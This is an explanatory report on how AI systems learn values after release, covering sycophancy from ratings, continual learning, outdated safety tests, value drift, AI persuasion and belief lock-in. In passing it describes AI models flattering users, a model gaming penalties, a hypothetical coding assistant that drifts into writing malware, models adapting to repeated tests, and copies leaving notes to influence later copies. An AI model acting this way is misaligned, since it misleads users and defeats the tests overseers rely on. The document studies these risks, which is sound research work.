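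Ratings seem to strengthen or weaken sycophancy more often than they create it. Models defer to claims after pretraining alone, and by the end of supervised fine-tuning they also give in to objections. But this is limited evidence about live ratings from users, because the open models learned from preferences that their developers had prepared in advance, and Bhatia and colleagues note that AI models often write and score such data. Shapira and colleagues also proved that a preference for agreement can have a larger effect when training optimizes for it more strongly.

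Who gives the ratings, and in what role, may matter more than whether a developer uses ratings at all. On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment differed by about 26 points, much more than the overall preference for agreement in any of the three datasets. Automated judges can add a few points to that preference when their instructions don't separate kindness from agreement. Memory had the largest effects on models already in use, but it barely affected two of the newer models, so a model can remember people without flattering them more.

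Yang and colleagues point out that much of the text used in supervised fine-tuning comes from larger models that have already been through preference training. A small model could therefore learn sycophancy by imitating a model that had learned it from human ratings. To test this, a developer could fine-tune two copies of a pretrained model on answers to the same questions, one with answers from a model before preference training and the other with answers from the same model afterwards. If only the second copy became sycophantic, human ratings would deserve more of the blame than the tests of individual training stages suggest.

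## Long-run change in the system and in the people it learns from

Most of the experiments so far treated people's values as fixed and measured how well a system learned them. Over several years, people's values change, and so does a system that keeps learning. The case for updating is strongest over such periods, because a frozen model can only become more out of date.

### A norm that changed

Suppose the founder starts her company and asks her assistant for interview questions for her first job candidate. Lists of such questions used to include "What do you earn now?" Many American states have since banned employers from asking this, partly because someone who was underpaid in one job can carry the low salary into the next. A model trained mostly on older advice will have seen the question recommended more often than criticised.

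*The Gold in Bias* (2026) calls such errors "temporal bias". *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), which tests whether models can reproduce ordinary people's judgements of what is reasonable, describes a "democratic lag" in which models reflect past majorities. The lag may be short in new models. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compares GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with successive waves of opinion surveys, and suggests that they match recent opinion more closely because the people who rate models' answers hold present-day views. If so, contact with people already helps keep models current, but that contact happens before release.

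Retraining would add recent text that explains the ban, and the developer could test the new model before anyone used it. But retraining is slow and expensive, and founders would keep getting the old advice in the meantime.

The assistant could instead look up current hiring rules before it answers. Rule changes would then take effect the same day, and anyone could correct a mistake by editing the page. However, the assistant has to notice that it should look, and it may never search for a rule against the salary question if it treats the question as harmless. In her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan adds that retrieval is not cumulative, so a model that has read the rule a thousand times is no better at remembering it.

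Live updating would change the weights as soon as users objected, but the candidates, who have reason to mind being asked about their salary, don't use the founder's assistant. The founder would probably find a candidate's salary useful to know, so her reactions could teach the assistant to keep suggesting the question. Mistakes are also harder to remove from weights than from a page. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), compares deleting a harmful document to fixing a reference, and removing a harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery. A company can restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but it loses everything else the model has learned since.

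In this example, the underlying value hardly changed. People already thought that equal work deserved equal pay, and they came to see that the salary question worked against equal pay. A model that grasps fairness can understand the reason for the ban once it reads about it, so retrieval should be enough if the assistant looks it up. Retrieval might not be enough if people came to care about something that earlier writers had hardly discussed.

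Individuals can change faster than societies. The founder may have been happy to take risks at 30 but want security after having a child. If she told the assistant, a dated note in its memory would be enough to record the change.

### Learning preferences in sequence

A system that does update its weights has to learn new preferences without losing old ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on six sets of preferences, one after another. The sets covered instruction-following, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. The method has three parts:

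1. Save a fifth of the examples from each set and mix them into later training.
2. Spend less effort on examples that the model has already learned.
3. After each set, find the part of the weight change that overlaps with earlier changes, and halve it before adding the change to the model.

For the second part, they replaced the usual loss, −log σ(r), with

−(1 − σ(r))² log σ(r),

where r measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than it did at the start, and σ is the curve used in RLHF. The squared factor is 0.78 for a pair that the model gets badly wrong (r = −2), 0.25 for one on which it hasn't moved (r = 0), and 0.01 for one it has learned well (r = 2).

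Li and colleagues measured forgetting by comparing the model's score on each earlier set just after training on it with its score on the same set at the end of training. A language model scored the answers out of 100.

| Training method | Average change on earlier sets | Final average over all six |
|---|---|---|
| One set after another, with no protection | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| Replaying saved examples | −6.7 | 49.1 |
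| Separate learned prompts | +3.3 | 34.0 |
| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| All six sets at once | – | 57.0 |

Separate prompts prevented forgetting, but the model that used them had learned little. LifeAlign did about as well as training on everything at once. Halving the overlap prevented most of the forgetting. Without either new component, the model lost 7.0 points on earlier sets. Adding only the new loss function reduced the drop to 4.5 points, while adding only the third step reduced it to almost nothing.

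Li and colleagues want models to keep up with shifting social values, but their six sets cover different kinds of preference rather than one preference as it changes over time. A reversed preference would be harder to handle. If the salary question were recommended in an early set and opposed in a later one, the saved examples would still recommend it. As the model learned the new norm, it would get those old examples wrong, and the new loss would give them more weight. Someone would have to know what had changed to find and delete them.

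Chan asks how a system could know what to keep constant and what to update. She borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's "web of beliefs", in which experience easily changes beliefs at the edge, while people hold more tightly to those at the centre, such as logic and fundamental values. Fairness would belong at the centre and interview advice at the edge. But if the centre never changed, any errors in it would remain, and Chan asks how developers could make sure it holds the right beliefs.

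### Tests that go out of date

Safety testing before release relies on people using the same model that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines CodeBot, a coding assistant that updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. In tests, it refuses to write malware. After release, some of the users it refuses reply, usually truthfully, that they are security professionals. CodeBot learns that complying satisfies users, so it refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it. After six months, the test report no longer describes the model people are using.

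Retesting would help, but thorough tests are too expensive to run all the time. Chan also points out that a model that keeps learning may adapt to repeated tests, especially if the results become part of its training. Quick checks like Cursor's can run before every release, but they find only the problems that someone thought to check for. Standard tests missed the harmful advice that Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot gave.

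Some tests may stay useful even when the right answers change. In Chan's example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, whatever the laws are that year. Similarly, the assistant should suggest the same interview questions for a man as for a woman, whether before or after the ban. A test like this can show whether the assistant is inconsistent, but not whether the questions are acceptable.

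The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may move from the version testers approved, logging what it learns, and separating the parts that hold safety behaviour from the parts that keep learning. It acknowledges none of these ideas is fully developed.

### How values might drift

Value drift is a gradual change in the values that a system expresses or acts on as it learns. Safety researchers have proposed three ways it could happen after release, but these are arguments about what future systems might do, not findings.

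One argument is that everyday work may reward bad habits. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and an assistant that learned for months from which sales pitches succeeded might become more manipulative. Developers can choose training tasks carefully before release, but customers choose the tasks the assistant learns from afterwards. This argument has the most evidence, since Composer learned to avoid penalties and several models learned to flatter.

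A system may also simplify its values by reflecting on them. A person who starts with ordinary moral beliefs may come to see them all as cases of one principle, such as reducing suffering. That principle could lead them to treat animals better, or to conclude that killing everyone would end suffering. In the founder's case, an assistant might decide that honesty, kindness and respect for her choices are all ways of keeping her satisfied, and then praise her plan. If saved, that conclusion would affect later conversations too. Researchers disagree about whether systems would question their goals in this way. A system can look for the best way to do a task without considering whether the task is worth doing, although it will sometimes have to consider whether a smaller step is.

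Values may spread between copies of a system that share a memory or weight updates. A copy that wanted to influence later copies would have a reason to leave them notes, so the desire for influence might spread more easily than other desires. This could happen only if at least one copy first acquired that desire.

All three risks depend on how far updates can take a system from the version developers tested, and on whether people can read what it has learned. A short file of notes is readable and can change the system only to a limited extent. Repeated changes to the weights are hard to read, and nothing automatically stops them from adding up. Both properties are matters of degree. Readable notes also have a drawback, since a system could copy them to another system more easily than it could copy weights.

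The same researchers grant that continual learning could also make systems safer. Monitors could read a system's memory as well as its answers, and developers could correct a fault soon after somebody found it. A system that remembered its past actions could explain them better, if it was honest.

### Measuring drift

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Jerry Kaplan, October 2026) proposes a way to tell real drift from noise. A model's answers vary, so two tests of an unchanged model can give different results. Kaplan calculates that a study would need about 4,000 independent answers from each version of the model to reliably distinguish a 0.4% rate of bad behaviour from a 0.9% rate.

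His main tests used 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether a model would decline more access than its task needed, and 30 about accepting human oversight. Each question had six wordings. He also used 35 harmful requests. To check the method, he first tested every model twice. On self-interest, the two results typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the differences were statistically significant about as often as expected by chance.

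Kaplan then caused drift on purpose by training copies of two small models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers. The table shows how much more or less often each model gave the acceptable answer about self-interest than a copy trained only on correct medical advice. He tested Qwen3.5-9B both with and without written reasoning before its answers.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama 3.1 8B |
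|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The copy trained on 75% harmful answers seemed unchanged with reasoning on, even though the method could detect a change of about 3 points. With reasoning off, the same copy was 30 points worse, so a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift. The model's reasoning was acceptable about as often as its answers, which suggests it was not concealing bad intentions.

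Kaplan suggests that reasoning may bring back the model's original safety training, or that training on direct answers mainly changes how a model behaves when it answers directly. In either case, the model could still reach the acceptable answer but no longer gave it as reliably without reasoning. Here again, training changed a model's conduct more than what it could work out. A company that shortens a model's reasoning to save money might therefore make it less safe.

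This experiment shows that bad advice on one subject can change a model's behaviour on another, and the argument about everyday work depends on that effect. However, the training was deliberate, and the harmful answers did not come from users' reactions. Kaplan's main tests did not cover flattery. He also kept only questions whose acceptable answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute. That makes sense for a test, but it leaves out contested and changing norms, where a developer would have to decide whether a change in the model was drift or progress.

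### Priorities that move during a conversation

The system may also affect the people it learns from. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults advise strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner would rather stay. Participants completed a values questionnaire after each dilemma. For the second dilemma, three-quarters first talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The others read a fixed AI-written text that set out the same considerations.

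Although the chatbots had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value, people who talked to one moved towards personal goals, such as success and independence, and away from social ones, such as security and caring for others. Compared with the readers, they moved by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a questionnaire with a six-point scale. Most of the shift came from giving more importance to achievement and power, and their concern for others hardly fell in absolute terms. By the next dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the difference had disappeared.

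The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the text, so some of the effect may have come from extra time to think. The dilemmas were also other people's, and the effect might be larger or smaller when people decide about their own lives.

Even a brief shift in a person's priorities could mislead a system that is learning from the conversation. If the assistant inferred the founder's priorities right after discussing her plans, it might record that she puts ambition ahead of security. That note would still affect later advice after the shift had faded. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before a conversation or some time after it. Asking people whether they liked the chatbot would not reveal the shift, because their ratings did not predict how far their priorities moved.

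### Quiet and open persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a much longer experiment, in which 3,160 people were randomly assigned to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

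This is the best evidence here against the fear that everyday use steadily changes people's minds. However, the quiet chatbot could address the subject only after users raised it, and most people probably don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The founder, by contrast, might discuss her company with her assistant every day. An opinion about one policy is also narrower than a value such as security.

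Open persuasion works in experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters or professional canvassers did, apparently because they could supply more information faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Rahman and colleagues cite another experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

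Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no sign of this power outside such studies. A plausible reason, offered by Velez and colleagues, is that a chatbot cannot make people sit through a persuasive conversation. That protects people less when they ask for advice, because they started the conversation themselves.

### When a model learns back what it taught

A system that influences people and then learns from them may mistake the effects of its own influence for evidence of their values. Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob showed how this could happen with one person. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studied what might happen to a whole population. Lock-in, as the paper uses the term, means that one set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and stays so while the alternatives fade away.

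In one mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy observations and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it includes their earlier beliefs, so they count the same observations twice. The AI then learns from their new beliefs and counts those observations again.

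Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives the AI's. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a false belief if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

Otherwise it reaches the truth. Each trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by roughly the left side. If the left side is 1.1, that evidence has 2.6 times its original weight after ten rounds, and chance errors in the early observations grow faster than new observations can correct them. If it is 0.9, the evidence keeps about a third of its weight after ten rounds. With 100 people, the group passes the threshold if both weights are just above 0.1.

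That may be harder than it looks for a product with a billion users because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to give each individual less weight in a larger group. The model also leaves out fact-checking and other sources of knowledge. It assumes that there is a true answer, so if people's priorities became more alike, the model would not show whether they had made a mistake.

The researchers also ran simulations in which a small language model played 100 people and the authority they consulted. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group moved close to one extreme. But the simulated people were told how much to trust the authority and never received new evidence.

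Qiu and colleagues used real conversations from WildChat to measure how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were, and whether the trend changed when the site switched to a new version of GPT. Variety fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures pointed towards less variety after version changes, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

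The researchers say they don't know why the drops occurred. People may use a new version for different purposes, and someone who asks about fewer moral topics hasn't necessarily changed their values. The data also cannot show that the new versions had learned from earlier users' beliefs, which the hypothesis requires.

Personalisation might not prevent lock-in, because the same loop can form between one person and one assistant. That loop makes it harder to test over the long term whether interaction improves a system's grasp of values. If the assistant predicts the founder's choices better after a year, it may have learned what she cares about, or she may have come to care about what it kept emphasising. Comparing its predictions with her current answers would not show which had happened. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen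 users. If it ran for long enough, researchers could see whether those users' values moved in the direction of the changes, and whether a system that learned from them then treated the changed values as the users' own.
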